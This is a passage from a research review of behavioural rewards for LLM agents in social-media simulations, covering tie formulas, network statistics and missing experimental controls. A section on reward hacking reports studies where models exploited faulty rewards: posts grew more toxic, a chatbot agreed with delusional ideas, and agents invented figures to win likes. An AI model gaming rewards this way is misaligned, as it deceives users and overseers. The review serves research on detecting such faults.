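| Three posts | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Two posts, one message | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| One post, two messages | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Three messages | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Three posts give the highest weighted sum, but either mixture comes closer to the targets. A coached agent may therefore score lower but behave more like the mixed user its designer intended.

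Targets can be too easy or out of reach. If all five weights are 0.2, an agent that receives one warm message scores 0.9 for emotional support, so the coach has no reason to help it improve further. An agent with all its weight on social interaction has a target of 1, but the average score on the platform cannot exceed 0.52 when β is 0.5.

### What the platform runs found

Scores generally rose both with and without the coach. Agents learned information seeking most easily and had the most trouble with social interaction and coordination.

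Agents with the coach learned some rewards faster in the early rounds, and their scores varied less. In the late rounds, the coach helped only with coordination and emotional support. Final scores were broadly similar with and without the coach, and Schneider and colleagues describe the overall gains as modest.

The paper does not give the scores behind these results, a statistical test, or the trade-off parameters and motive weights. It also describes the agents as adapting through "bandit-style updates". A bandit algorithm keeps an estimate of the reward from each option and balances trying new options against repeating good ones. The published prompts contain no such estimates. The nearest equivalent is the reminder of the best round, which may have been good only because other agents happened to be generous.

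Four sets of runs would show whether the agents learned from their scores. Two sets would keep the rules in the planning prompt and two would omit them. In each pair, agents in one set would see their true scores and agents in the other would see scores shuffled between agents. If the true rewards rose just as much with shuffled scores, the scores could not have caused the rise.

### Whether models learn from a score in the prompt

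Similar tests on other tasks have given conflicting results. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models the same problem repeatedly, each time adding the earlier attempts and their scores to the prompt. One task was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, although the scores were only its own estimates of how promising each step was. Taking the best of many independent answers solved 49%.

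Song and colleagues found that performance dropped without the reward. They also had a model write abstracts for papers, scoring each attempt by how much of the real abstract's wording it contained. The model kept improving over 200 attempts, while other methods soon levelled off. This is their most persuasive result, because the papers were published after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the abstracts.

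In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On programming problems and a text-based science game, they kept the attempts in the prompt but flipped the scores, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them. In each case, the model improved almost as much as it did with the real scores.

In a second experiment, six models saw the same five attempts under each condition. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, only 14 showed an improvement that depended on the true scores. In another 133, the model improved but did at least as well with flipped or random scores. Kwon and colleagues counted ties among these 133, so they may have missed some small effects.

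Showing the model earlier attempts also led it to copy them. When it saw only the problem, 16% of its programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts. When it saw those attempts without scores, 34% did. Adding the true scores made it slightly more likely to repeat the best attempt and slightly less likely to repeat the worst. An instruction to try something different hardly reduced the copying.

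Kwon and colleagues' experiment better tests whether the content of a score matters, because one of Song and colleagues' controls set every score to zero, which removes information but also labels every attempt a failure. But Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models with at most ten attempts in the prompt, so larger models with longer histories may make better use of scores.

Agents on Schneider and colleagues' platform have less to learn from than the models in either study. They see their latest round and a summary of their best one, and their scores also depend on what 29 other agents do, so the rules in the prompt probably influence GPT-4o mini more than the scores do. The summary may encourage an agent to repeat its best round even if the high score was luck.

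### Reward hacking without training

A model can exploit a faulty reward even without training on it. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. In 2024, for example, Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise its social media posts in response to engagement, and the posts became more toxic.

*COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from faulty test cases on programming tasks. Even the latest models were sensitive to incorrect feedback and showed considerable reward hacking. Training on deliberately corrupted examples reduced the reward hacking somewhat.

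This seems to conflict with Kwon and colleagues' finding that false scores made little difference. A likely explanation is that a failed test shows a model what to change, while a score shows only whether the result was good or bad. If so, the coach's tips and the rules in the planning prompt are more likely than the scores to lead agents to exploit a loophole. One example is the coach's option, discussed earlier, of inviting mentions in return.

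*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, also warns that when the same model writes and judges a text, it may learn to exploit its own preferences as a judge. On Schneider and colleagues' platform, GPT-4o mini writes the posts and casts the votes, so agents could collect likes for a style that doesn't appeal to people.

A designer could also have an agent draft several posts and publish the one with the highest predicted reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger selection by an imperfect reward typically raises true quality at first and then lowers it, and shows that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of such methods.

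### Training on conversations

Training exposes a model to far more attempts than a prompt can hold. Much of this work uses role-played conversations from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Two characters, each with a private goal, meet in one of 90 scenarios. In one, two friends are camping on a cold night, and one wants to keep a blanket to herself while the other wants to share it. Afterwards, a judge scores each character on seven scales, including goal completion (0 to 10), the relationship (−5 to 5) and knowledge gained (0 to 10).

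These scores cover the whole conversation, so they do not show which remarks helped. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate every remark's contribution from 0 to 1. They multiplied this rating by the final score, so if a character scored 8 for its goal, a remark rated 0.75 received a reward of 6. They did the same for relationship and knowledge, then put the three rewards on a common scale and averaged them.

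A second model learned to predict this combined reward from the conversation up to that point. Yu and colleagues used its predictions to train Qwen2.5-7B, which had already learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. The table gives average scores on the 14 hardest scenarios.

| Training | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Goal reward, the same for every remark | 5.61 | 1.84 | 4.14 |
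| Goal reward, credited to remarks | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 |
| Relationship reward, credited to remarks | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 |
| Knowledge reward, credited to remarks | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 |
| All three, credited to remarks | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 |

When every remark received the same reward, the model pursued its goals less successfully than after imitation alone. The rewards also had to take the whole conversation into account. When GPT-4o rated each remark without seeing what followed, the final model scored only 6.69 for its goals. Schneider and colleagues' agents have a similar problem because they get their scores after a round of three actions and have to work out how much each action contributed.

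The relationship reward raised goal completion as much as the goal reward did, so a better score on one motive does not prove that the agent was pursuing that motive. An agent on the platform might likewise score higher for emotional support because it had become more sociable in general.

Yu and colleagues also asked people to rate goal completion. The model trained only on the goal reward beat an earlier method by 0.37 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.39 in human ratings. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's rating by another 0.60 points, but the human rating by only 0.09. Since GPT-4o had also supplied the training labels, the model may have learned partly to produce behaviour that GPT-4o rates highly. Yu and colleagues reject this explanation because the improvement held with five different judge models and five different conversation partners. However, all the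 judges were language models and may share biases that people do not have.

### Training for different users and for results

The same score can mean different things for agents with different motives. On Schneider and colleagues' platform, 0.5 is close to the highest possible average for social interaction but a poor result for emotional support. In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem when training a chatbot for simulated users with hidden preferences. Some users wanted practical advice, for example, and others wanted someone to listen.

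Wang and colleagues' method builds on GRPO, a common training algorithm that has the model attempt the same conversation several times. GRPO rewards each attempt by how far its score is above or below the average, relative to how much the scores vary. A few attempts are too few to estimate that variation reliably, so they estimated it from all users with the same preference, while still comparing each attempt with the average for its own user.

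On 100 new personas, the trained chatbot satisfied the hidden preference in 64% of conversations, compared with 55% for ordinary GRPO. A third method, which pooled all users regardless of preference, reached 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Claude Sonnet 4 both played the users and judged the conversations, and no people checked its judgements.

A reward based on a measurable result doesn't need a judge. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six bargaining or scheduling tasks. In the price negotiations, the reward is the share of the bargaining range that the agent captures. If the seller would accept 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100, a price of 70 gives the buyer a reward of 0.75.

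Hua and colleagues trained a separate version for each task. The average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.2 (0.613) but below GPT-5.5 (0.708). Mou and colleagues had found that agents did worst at competition and conflict. The higher scores after training suggest that it can correct some of that weakness.

Reinforcement learning alone failed on one of the price tasks. Before training, only 3% of the model's opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, so it rarely discovered that low offers work. Hua and colleagues first had to train it on examples of good bargaining. Afterwards, 78% of its opening offers were below target. A loophole in a social reward may likewise go unnoticed if agents never try the behaviour that exploits it.

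Training on one task also affected others. The version trained to schedule meetings got worse at negotiating prices, falling from 0.318 to 0.167 on one task. An agent trained only to collect likes could similarly change how it writes direct messages, even though those messages earn no likes.

Training experiments need a control for the reward, just as prompt experiments do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) investigates why language models can improve even when their training rewards are random. A designer who trains agents on a social reward should therefore train a second group on random scores and compare the two.

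### Comparing the routes

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares training with a method that resembles the coach. One model attempts a task, and a second model uses the attempts and their rewards to rewrite the first model's prompt. The method tests each new prompt and discards it if the average reward does not improve. Schneider and colleagues' coach has no such test, so its bad tips count as much as its good ones.

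Biddulph and Carroll applied both methods to three deliberately faulty rewards, one of which rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user tended to trust AI. Among models that often exploited the faults, the rewritten prompts described the exploit more consistently than the trained models' written reasoning did. When another model removed the instructions describing the exploit, reward hacking fell and performance on the intended task improved.

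Training needed 20 to 160 times as many attempts, but in two of the three settings it reached a higher reward than any prompt. The models that rewrote the prompts also seemed to avoid suggesting exploits until Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for them. A prompt also need not mention behaviour the model already shows. For example, if agents are already friendly, a prompt optimised for emotional support may not reveal how much the reward depends on friendliness.

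The table extends the comparison to behavioural rewards. The last column is an inference from the experiments and formulas discussed so far.

| Route | Pressure to raise the score | How long the change lasts | Faults it is likely to expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | Weak, at least over a few rounds | While the text stays in the prompt | Those that ordinary behaviour already triggers, such as rewarding an unread post |
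| Coach or rewritten prompt | Stronger if the program tests each change | Until someone edits the prompt | Those that a model can put into words, such as trading mentions |
| Training | Strongest | Until further training | Those that pay off over many attempts, including ones that nobody has described |

A designer could use the stronger methods to test a formula before using it in a simulation. Running a prompt optimiser on each of the five rewards would show whether the optimised prompts encourage flooding, empty messages or provoking insults. Training agents on the rewards could then expose exploits that the optimiser missed. In El and Zou's experiment, training produced invented figures in posts that compete for likes.

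People do not maximise a score, so the method that finds the most faults may not be the best one for imitating them. The difference in how long the effects last may be more useful. If a platform hides its like counts, an agent that relies on scores in its prompt can change its behaviour in the next round, like an occasional poster who responds to feedback. An agent trained to post for likes will tend to continue because its parameters no longer change, and so resembles someone with a strong posting habit. A designer could include both kinds of agent, using Turner and colleagues' estimates of habit to decide how many of each. To reproduce the way a person's habit gradually fades, the designer would have to keep training the second kind during the run.

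## What groups of rewarded agents do, and whether the rewards explain it

Schneider and colleagues report that their agents formed social ties and that the resulting networks resemble real online communities. This would support using behavioural rewards only if the program's definition of a tie captures something like a relationship and the ties depend on the rewards.

### How a tie grows and fades

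Ties have a direction. For two agents, Ana and Ben, Ana's tie to Ben depends on what Ana does towards Ben, and the program stores Ben's tie to Ana as a separate number. Every tie starts at 0.

At the end of a round, the program checks whether Ana had any contact with Ben. Contact means that she sent him a direct message, mentioned him in public, commented on his post, or liked or disliked something he wrote. If she did none of these things, the tie decays:

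new tie = (1 − δ) × old tie

If she had contact with him, the tie can grow:

new tie = old tie + the smaller of Δ and (1 − old tie) × (e − ξ)

Here e is an evidence score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the contact. If e does not exceed the threshold ξ, the tie does not change. Δ is the most a tie can grow in one round, and the factor (1 − old tie) slows growth as the tie gets stronger.

The evidence score combines four signals.

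| Signal | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0 or 1 | Whether Ana raised a topic that was new to Ben |
| Approval | −1 to 1 | Her likes minus her dislikes of his content, divided by all her votes on it |
| Reciprocity | 0 to 1 | How evenly the two have liked each other's content in recent rounds |
| Tone | −1 to 1 | Average sentiment of her direct messages to him, if she cast no votes on his content |

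The paper requires that stronger signals produce a higher evidence score, but it does not give the function that combines them or the values of δ, Δ and ξ. The example below uses an invented function and invented values. The function adds the four signals, divides by 3 (the maximum sum, because approval and tone never count together) and replaces a negative result with 0. The threshold ξ is 0.2, the cap Δ is 0.3 and the decay rate δ is 0.2.

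| Round | What happens | Evidence | Tie from Ana to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben like each other's posts, and hers raises a topic new to him | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Ana dislikes Ben's comment and raises nothing new, and he likes nothing of hers | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Ana has no contact with Ben | None | 0.24 |

In round 1, the evidence exceeds the threshold by 0.8, but the cap limits growth to 0.3. In round 2, approval is −1 and reciprocity is still 1, because the two have given each other the same number of likes. The signals cancel out and the tie stays the same. In round 3, the tie loses a fifth of its strength.

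### Dislikes count as contact

The tie did not weaken in round 2 because a dislike counts as contact. If Ana disliked something by Ben in every round, the tie would stay at 0.30, whereas without any contact it would halve in about three rounds. Even hostile contact cannot weaken a tie, because the program never subtracts anything in a round with contact.

Hostile contact may even strengthen a tie. If Ana had also raised a new topic in round 2, the evidence would have been 0.33 and the tie would have grown to 0.39. The reciprocity signal contributes to this because it equals 1 for two agents who have never liked anything by each other. Under the same assumptions, an agent that dislikes another's posts and raises a new topic in every round has a tie of 0.51 to that agent after five rounds, with no likes on either side. Combining the signals differently could prevent this growth, but hostile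 contact would still protect the tie from decay.

This would be reasonable if a tie only meant regular contact, which opponents can also have. The disagreers that Yuan and colleagues found on Reddit, for example, keep returning to people who have disagreed with them. But Schneider and colleagues describe their ties in terms of support and alignment, and their title is about making friends. A designer could store hostility as a second number for each pair to distinguish networks of friends from networks of opponents.

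Schneider and colleagues also tried obtaining the evidence from a language model, which plays the agent, reads the last round's exchanges and scores each partner from 0 to 5. Its instructions are to give a 0 if the exchange was mixed or negative. A hostile exchange should then no longer strengthen a tie, although it still stops the tie from decaying.

Agents also make contact very easily, because each one considers every public post and comment. If an agent has a 50% chance of voting on each item it reads, and another agent publishes three items in a round, the chance that the first agent votes on at least one of them is 87.5%. Most ties on such a platform would therefore rarely decay.

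### The networks that formed

After round 15, the program averages the two ties between each pair of agents and draws a link if the average exceeds a threshold. Schneider and colleagues then compare the resulting network with published figures for real networks.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Linked pairs as a share of all pairs | Model-scored ties more often in or near the real range than formula ties |
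| Clustering | How often two agents linked to the same agent are also linked to each other | As for density |
| Average path length | Average number of links on the shortest route between two agents | As for density |
| Largest connected component | Share of agents in the largest group joined by some route | Nearly all agents with both kinds of tie |
| Modularity | How far links concentrate within groups, compared with chance | Below real networks on average with both kinds of tie |

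The results for formula ties varied more with the threshold. Coaching raised the median number of links per agent, and model-scored ties gave a higher median than formula ties at every threshold.

Some of these results would be hard to avoid with only 30 agents. If a program linked a fifth of the 435 possible pairs at random, all 30 agents would be joined in a single network more than 90% of the time. A large connected component is therefore almost no evidence of how agents behave.

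The first three measures also vary together. In a random network of 30 agents with a density of 0.3, clustering is about 0.3 and the average path has about 1.75 links. At a density of 0.5, the figures are about 0.5 and 1.5. The threshold determines the density, so a threshold that gives a realistic density can make the other two measures realistic as well. To find out whether the agents cluster more than chance predicts, the researchers would have to compare each network with random ones in which each agent keeps the same number of links as in the original.

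The networks fell short only on modularity, which is the most informative of the five measures for the platform's intended uses, such as studying echo chambers. This is not surprising, because everyone on the platform reads everything. People on a large network see only a small part of it, so groups can form that hardly know of each other. With few repeated runs, it is unclear how much the figures would change if the same agents started again.

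### What the benchmark shows

The figures for real networks come from *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily*, a 2025 paper by Chang and colleagues. (Homophily is the tendency of similar people to connect.) These figures are a fair benchmark only for networks of similar size, because someone with six contacts is linked to 21% of the others in a group of 30 but to 0.2% in a group of 3,000.

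A more serious problem is that a language model can evidently produce plausible network statistics without rewards, memory or conversation, so a match on those statistics is weak evidence that any of these matter. Chang and colleagues had language models generate social networks directly, without letting any agents talk to each other, and as their title states, these networks were structurally realistic too.

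A network can also have a realistic structure even when agents choose their connections unrealistically, as the exaggerated political homophily shows. Schneider and colleagues define a measure of homophily but do not discuss any results for it. Their agents debate climate change, so the researchers could check whether agents who agree are more closely tied than those who do not.

### Whether the rewards caused the ties

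The rewards and the tie rule draw on many of the same events.

| Event | Reward it can raise | Effect on the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Social interaction, for both agents | Contact |
| Reply to a direct message | Coordination, for the agent replying | Contact |
| Comment on a post | Social interaction, for both agents | Contact |
| Mention | Coordination, for the agent mentioned | Contact |
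| Like on a post | Self-presentation, for the author | Contact, approval and reciprocity |
| New topic | Information seeking, for readers | Novelty |
| Friendly direct message | Emotional support, for the recipient | Tone |

If agents send more messages to raise their scores, their ties become stronger by definition. That would be a rather trivial effect of the rewards, and it would not show that the agents had come to prefer particular partners.

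The effect of coaching also has a simple explanation. The coach is instructed to encourage variety in partners, and most of its tips name a user to approach. An agent that follows these tips will contact more of the other agents, so the number of links should rise even if the agent learns nothing from its score.

Voting can also build ties between agents without any reward score, because agents take past relations into account when they vote. A friendly first exchange can lead to a like, which strengthens the tie and makes the next like more likely.

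### The missing controls

Schneider and colleagues' revised paper does not report a run without rewards. Several other comparisons would also help explain the networks.

| Run | What changes | Result that would suggest the rewards matter |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | The prompt omits scores, reward definitions and motive weights | Different networks from those of rewarded agents |
| Shuffled rewards | Each agent sees another agent's score | Different networks from those with true scores |
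| One motive at a time | All agents have their full weight on the same motive | Different networks for different motives, such as denser ones for social interaction than for information seeking |
| Random behaviour | The program picks actions, recipients and votes at random | Rewarded networks that differ clearly from what the tie rule produces by itself |

Changing the motive also changes which behavioural rules the planning prompt emphasises, and these rules could produce more ties even if the score had no effect. Running each motive with both true and shuffled scores would separate the effect of the rules from that of the score.

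The workload would be manageable. Ten runs of each condition would make 90 runs, with the five motives counted separately and the normal setup included. These would take roughly 200,000 calls to the model for planning, writing and voting. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* describes a simulation that needed about 300,000 calls to the same model, GPT-4o mini, with each call covering a feed of 40 posts.

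Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt without rewards still influences agents. Their paper, *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, describes a simulation of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. In some runs the prompt described liking or reposting as the usual way to respond, and in others it described no norm. Without a norm, agents in the runs with the shortest feeds liked 75% of the posts they responded to, quoted 24% with a comment, and hardly ever reposted. Peng and colleagues conclude that a default prompt is not a blank control. Several differently worded prompts without rewards would therefore be safer as a control than one.

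The platform's fixed number of actions could also hide an effect of the rewards. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do more when an algorithm selects their feed than when posts appear in chronological order. With a limit of 12 actions per episode, they found no meaningful difference, because agents came close to the limit with either kind of feed. With a limit of 20, agents took 16.9 actions with one of the algorithms and 15.6 with the chronological feed.

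That is an implausible amount of activity for a feed of ten posts. When Sarangi and colleagues prompted the agents to behave more realistically, activity fell to about two actions and the difference between the feeds narrowed or disappeared. Schneider and colleagues' platform limits agents to three actions per round, so an agent that would otherwise send ten messages looks the same as one that would send only three.

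### An experiment that changed only the objective

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) changed the agents' objective while keeping the environment the same. Five agents, built on different small models, started with a supply of energy and used some of it for every word they generated. The two larger models used more per word. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, which served as jobs, and an agent without energy was inactive until another donated some. In one condition, agents were prompted to maximise their own energy, and in the other, the group's total energy. Both conditions used the same five random seeds, so the jobs were the same.

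Agents with the individual goal never donated. With the group goal, four of the five did, and donations made up 29% of one agent's actions. Almost all the donations went to the two larger models. As a result, one stayed active for an average of 19 rounds instead of 14, and the other for 10 instead of 5. Donating left the donors worse off. The one that gave the most ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which never happened to it under the individual goal, and no agent earned more than it spent.

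Because so little else differed, the change of goal very probably caused the donations. Hansen and colleagues then removed the extra energy deduction for larger models. No agent ran out of energy, and donations stopped, even with the group goal. The goal therefore led agents to donate only when another agent was at risk of running out of energy. A behavioural reward could likewise have a strong effect in one environment and none in another, so a single successful run is weak evidence about the reward itself.

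Every run in this experiment had an objective, so the experiment does not show what the agents would do without one. It also had only five runs per condition and used small models.

### Agents without designed rewards

Chirper.ai hosts the best-documented large population of LLM agents with no designed reward to maximise. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* covers about 32,000 of its agents, who wrote over 7 million posts between April 2023 and May 2024. Most have a backstory, and each chooses whether to post, reply, vote, search, or follow someone.

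The agents formed a network with several features of human social networks. They were 1.9 times more likely than chance to follow agents whose posts at the time were similar to their own. About 43% of follows were mutual, which is comparable to human networks. Clustering was in the range found on Twitter but lower than on Facebook.

Other features were less human. Unusually many agents had between 10 and 25 connections, a pattern that earlier researchers attributed to bots when they saw it on human platforms. The average path had three links, about the same as in random networks with the same number of links per agent, so the network had no clear small-world structure (short paths combined with strong clustering).

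The study also compared political homophily on Chirper.ai with homophily in human networks and in the networks that Chang and colleagues' language models generated. In the first two rows below, a value of 1 is the level expected by chance.

| Measure | Human networks | Generated by language models | Chirper.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between liberals and conservatives | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Links within the same group | 1.40 | 1.69 | 1.23 |
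| Assortativity (0 is random mixing, 1 is complete separation) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The measures seem to contradict each other, since Chirper.ai has fewer links between the groups than human networks but also the lowest values in the other two rows. Group sizes explain part of this. The analysis included 1,678 liberal agents and only 310 conservative ones, so most links would be between liberals even by chance. If the two groups had no links to each other, the figure for links within groups would be only 1.36.

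Assortativity also accounts for how many links each group has. Its low value suggests that conservative agents had few links of any kind, which would make links between the groups rare even if agents had no preference for their own side. Studies of homophily on simulated platforms should therefore use several measures and report the group sizes.

Posts by connected agents on Chirper.ai also became about six times as similar after a year, including among the 4,805 agents without a backstory. This is consistent with social influence, but all agents may have drifted towards a common style. Their posts did become easier for an AI-text detector to recognise. Measuring the similarity of unconnected pairs over the same period would help to distinguish the two explanations. The study is presented as descriptive, not causal.

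The Moltbook studies also give little reason to think that agents need a score to behave as a group. Li and colleagues found no sign that votes changed what agents wrote, but the network still developed communities, popular accounts and waves of near-identical posts. Shared training and instructions from human owners can produce these patterns.

These platforms are much larger than a room of 30 agents and work differently, so they cannot replace a run without rewards. But they show that homophily and mutual ties can appear without rewards, so finding either in a rewarded group is not evidence that the rewards caused it.

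### Polarisation from approval alone

A simple formal model shows what approval could do to a group if agents did learn from it. In *Opinion polarization by learning from social feedback* (2019), Banisch and Olbrich gave each simulated person two possible opinions and a running value for each. A person states the opinion with the higher value to a randomly chosen neighbour. Feedback is +1 if the neighbour agrees and −1 if not, and the value of the stated opinion becomes

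(1 − α) × old value + α × feedback

where α is a learning rate. Suppose α is 0.2, the favoured opinion has a value of 0.5 and the other has a value of 0. After one disagreement the favoured opinion drops to 0.2, and after a second it drops to −0.04, so the person switches.

The effect on the group depends on who talks to whom. Suppose there are two camps, and everyone has ten neighbours in their own camp and three in the other. Stating the camp's opinion earns an average of (10 − 3) / 13, or +0.54, so both camps become more convinced. Approval and an already divided network are enough to produce this polarisation, even if nobody dislikes the other side or refuses to listen to it.

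On Schneider and colleagues' platform, every agent is a neighbour of every other agent. If 18 agents hold one opinion and 12 the other, a member of the minority meets 11 who agree and 18 who disagree, for an average reward of −0.24, while a member of the majority averages +0.17. If the agents learned from likes as the model assumes, the minority would adopt the majority opinion, so the self-presentation reward would lead to consensus rather than echo chambers. To study echo chambers, a designer would have to restrict what each agent sees.

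LLM agents may not behave like the people in this model, since there is only weak evidence that they learn from votes or scores. They can also polarise for other reasons. Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt a published echo-chamber simulation in which agents without designed rewards exchange opinions over several simulated days. They reproduced its main result, then varied the agents in a Twitter-like version.

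| Agents | Final polarisation | Correlation between neighbours' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, original memory | 2.99 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini, simpler memory | 2.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini, simpler memory, no record of own past decisions | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, original memory | 2.61 | −0.11 |

With Qwen, neighbouring agents did not think alike, so they did not form echo chambers. A record of past decisions seems to keep agents' opinions stable, because removing it made their beliefs more changeable. Schneider and colleagues also gave their agents a memory for opinions, and they tested only one model. The memory and the choice of model could have affected the networks as much as the rewards did.

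### Comparisons with human behaviour

Few simulations of social media test their results against people. Peng and colleagues tested theirs less directly, by checking whether changes in conditions shifted the agents' behaviour in the directions that theories of human behaviour predict. Their 558 agents ran on a Qwen model with about 8 billion parameters and had profiles and follower links based on real Weibo users. The researchers varied the number of posts in the feed and the norm in the prompt, but let the counts of likes and reposts develop during the run.

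All three factors had an effect. In the runs without a norm, agents that saw about 33 posts had 73% lower odds of responding to a post with no likes or reposts than agents that saw about 7. Posts that were already popular got far more responses. When the prompt described reposting as typical, reposts rose from under 2% of responses to between 62% and 83%, depending on feed length. The factors also interacted. Under the reposting norm, a long feed made agents less likely to respond to unpopular posts but more likely to respond to popular ones.

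Peng and colleagues argue that agents who merely obeyed the prompt would have responded to the norm in the same way everywhere. That is reasonable, but two of the main results have simpler explanations. If an agent always responded to exactly one post, its odds of responding to any given post would be 81% lower in a feed of 33 posts than in a feed of 7, even if it wasn't overloaded. The popularity of posts was also not random, because all the agents ran on the same model and a post that appealed to one would probably appeal to the next, even if neither could see the count. Showing agents randomly assigned counts would settle whether the counts themselves influenced them, as Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did with human users in a 2013 experiment.

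*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* compares the size of a simulated effect with that found in a field experiment. The 13,835 simulated agents each had an age, a gender and a level of education, but no reward. In each of 20 steps, they saw 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. Some agents received two or four extra news posts per feed. In the field experiment, a change to YouTube's recommendations led people to watch more news.

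| | Rise in news as a share of the feed | Rise in news as a share of activity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 12.0 points | 16.3 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two extra posts | 4.9 points | 6.6 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four extra posts | 9.9 points | 11.0 points | 1.11 |

The paper describes the ratios as closely aligned, but an agent that responded to posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because news would make up the same share of its activity as of its feed. The ratio for four extra posts is closer to 1 than to the human ratio. The two studies also measured different behaviour, since the people watched videos and the agents responded to short texts.

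The largest effect in the simulation, which has no human benchmark, came from moving two news posts to the top of the feed. This raised responses to news from 0.23 per step, when the posts were in random positions, to 1.62. But in the unmodified feeds, 70% of all responses went to the first three posts, whatever their topic. People also favour the top of a feed, but a language model reads the entire feed as one long prompt and may favour the beginning for different reasons. The paper therefore advises caution about the size of the effect.

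The analysis also excluded 1,165 agents that never responded to anything. The same criterion would exclude human users who only read, so the remaining agents represent active users at best.

A simulation without behavioural rewards came fairly close to a human result in at least one condition. A designer who adds rewards should be able to show that they bring the simulation closer, by running the same test with and without them.

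### Emergence or recall

Agents may match human behaviour well because their language models were trained on a great deal of text about social networks, including the research that simulations try to reproduce. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes this argument about a simulation in which agents matched names in pairs and gradually settled on a shared convention. Barrie and Törnberg found that the models could identify the type of game and describe how it usually ends. The agents might therefore have reproduced a known result instead of arriving at it through interaction, and their behaviour alone cannot show which.

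The researchers who ran that simulation replied that contamination is a real concern but does not rule out emergence. They pointed out that the dynamics differed between models, which shows that the outcome is not a single memorised answer, although different models may have memorised different answers.

The objection applies to Schneider and colleagues' networks as well. Any language model has been trained on text describing how people return favours and seek out those who agree with them. The planning prompt even states one of the expected outcomes, that a supportive tone elicits supportive replies, so an agent that acts on it has not discovered reciprocity.

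Unfamiliar situations make it less likely that models are recalling a known result. Hansen and colleagues' energy economy was new, and donations stopped once nobody needed them. A memorised result seems unlikely to explain that, though the models may still have drawn on general knowledge about helping people in need. Varying one component at a time, as Sarangi and colleagues did, can show whether an outcome depends on interaction. If agents form the same network when they cannot read each other's messages, their conversations did not produce it.

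Whether the agents recall or discover human behaviour matters even to someone who only wants to predict the effect of a change to a platform, because recall is likely to fail for changes that nobody has tried yet. Those are the changes a digital twin would be most useful for. The study of news interventions proposes testing this by publishing the simulation's prediction before running the experiment with people. One result that could be tested this way is that agents responded to news posts about 50% more often when the posts appeared to come from a celebrity, since there is no directly comparable human study that the model could have been trained on.
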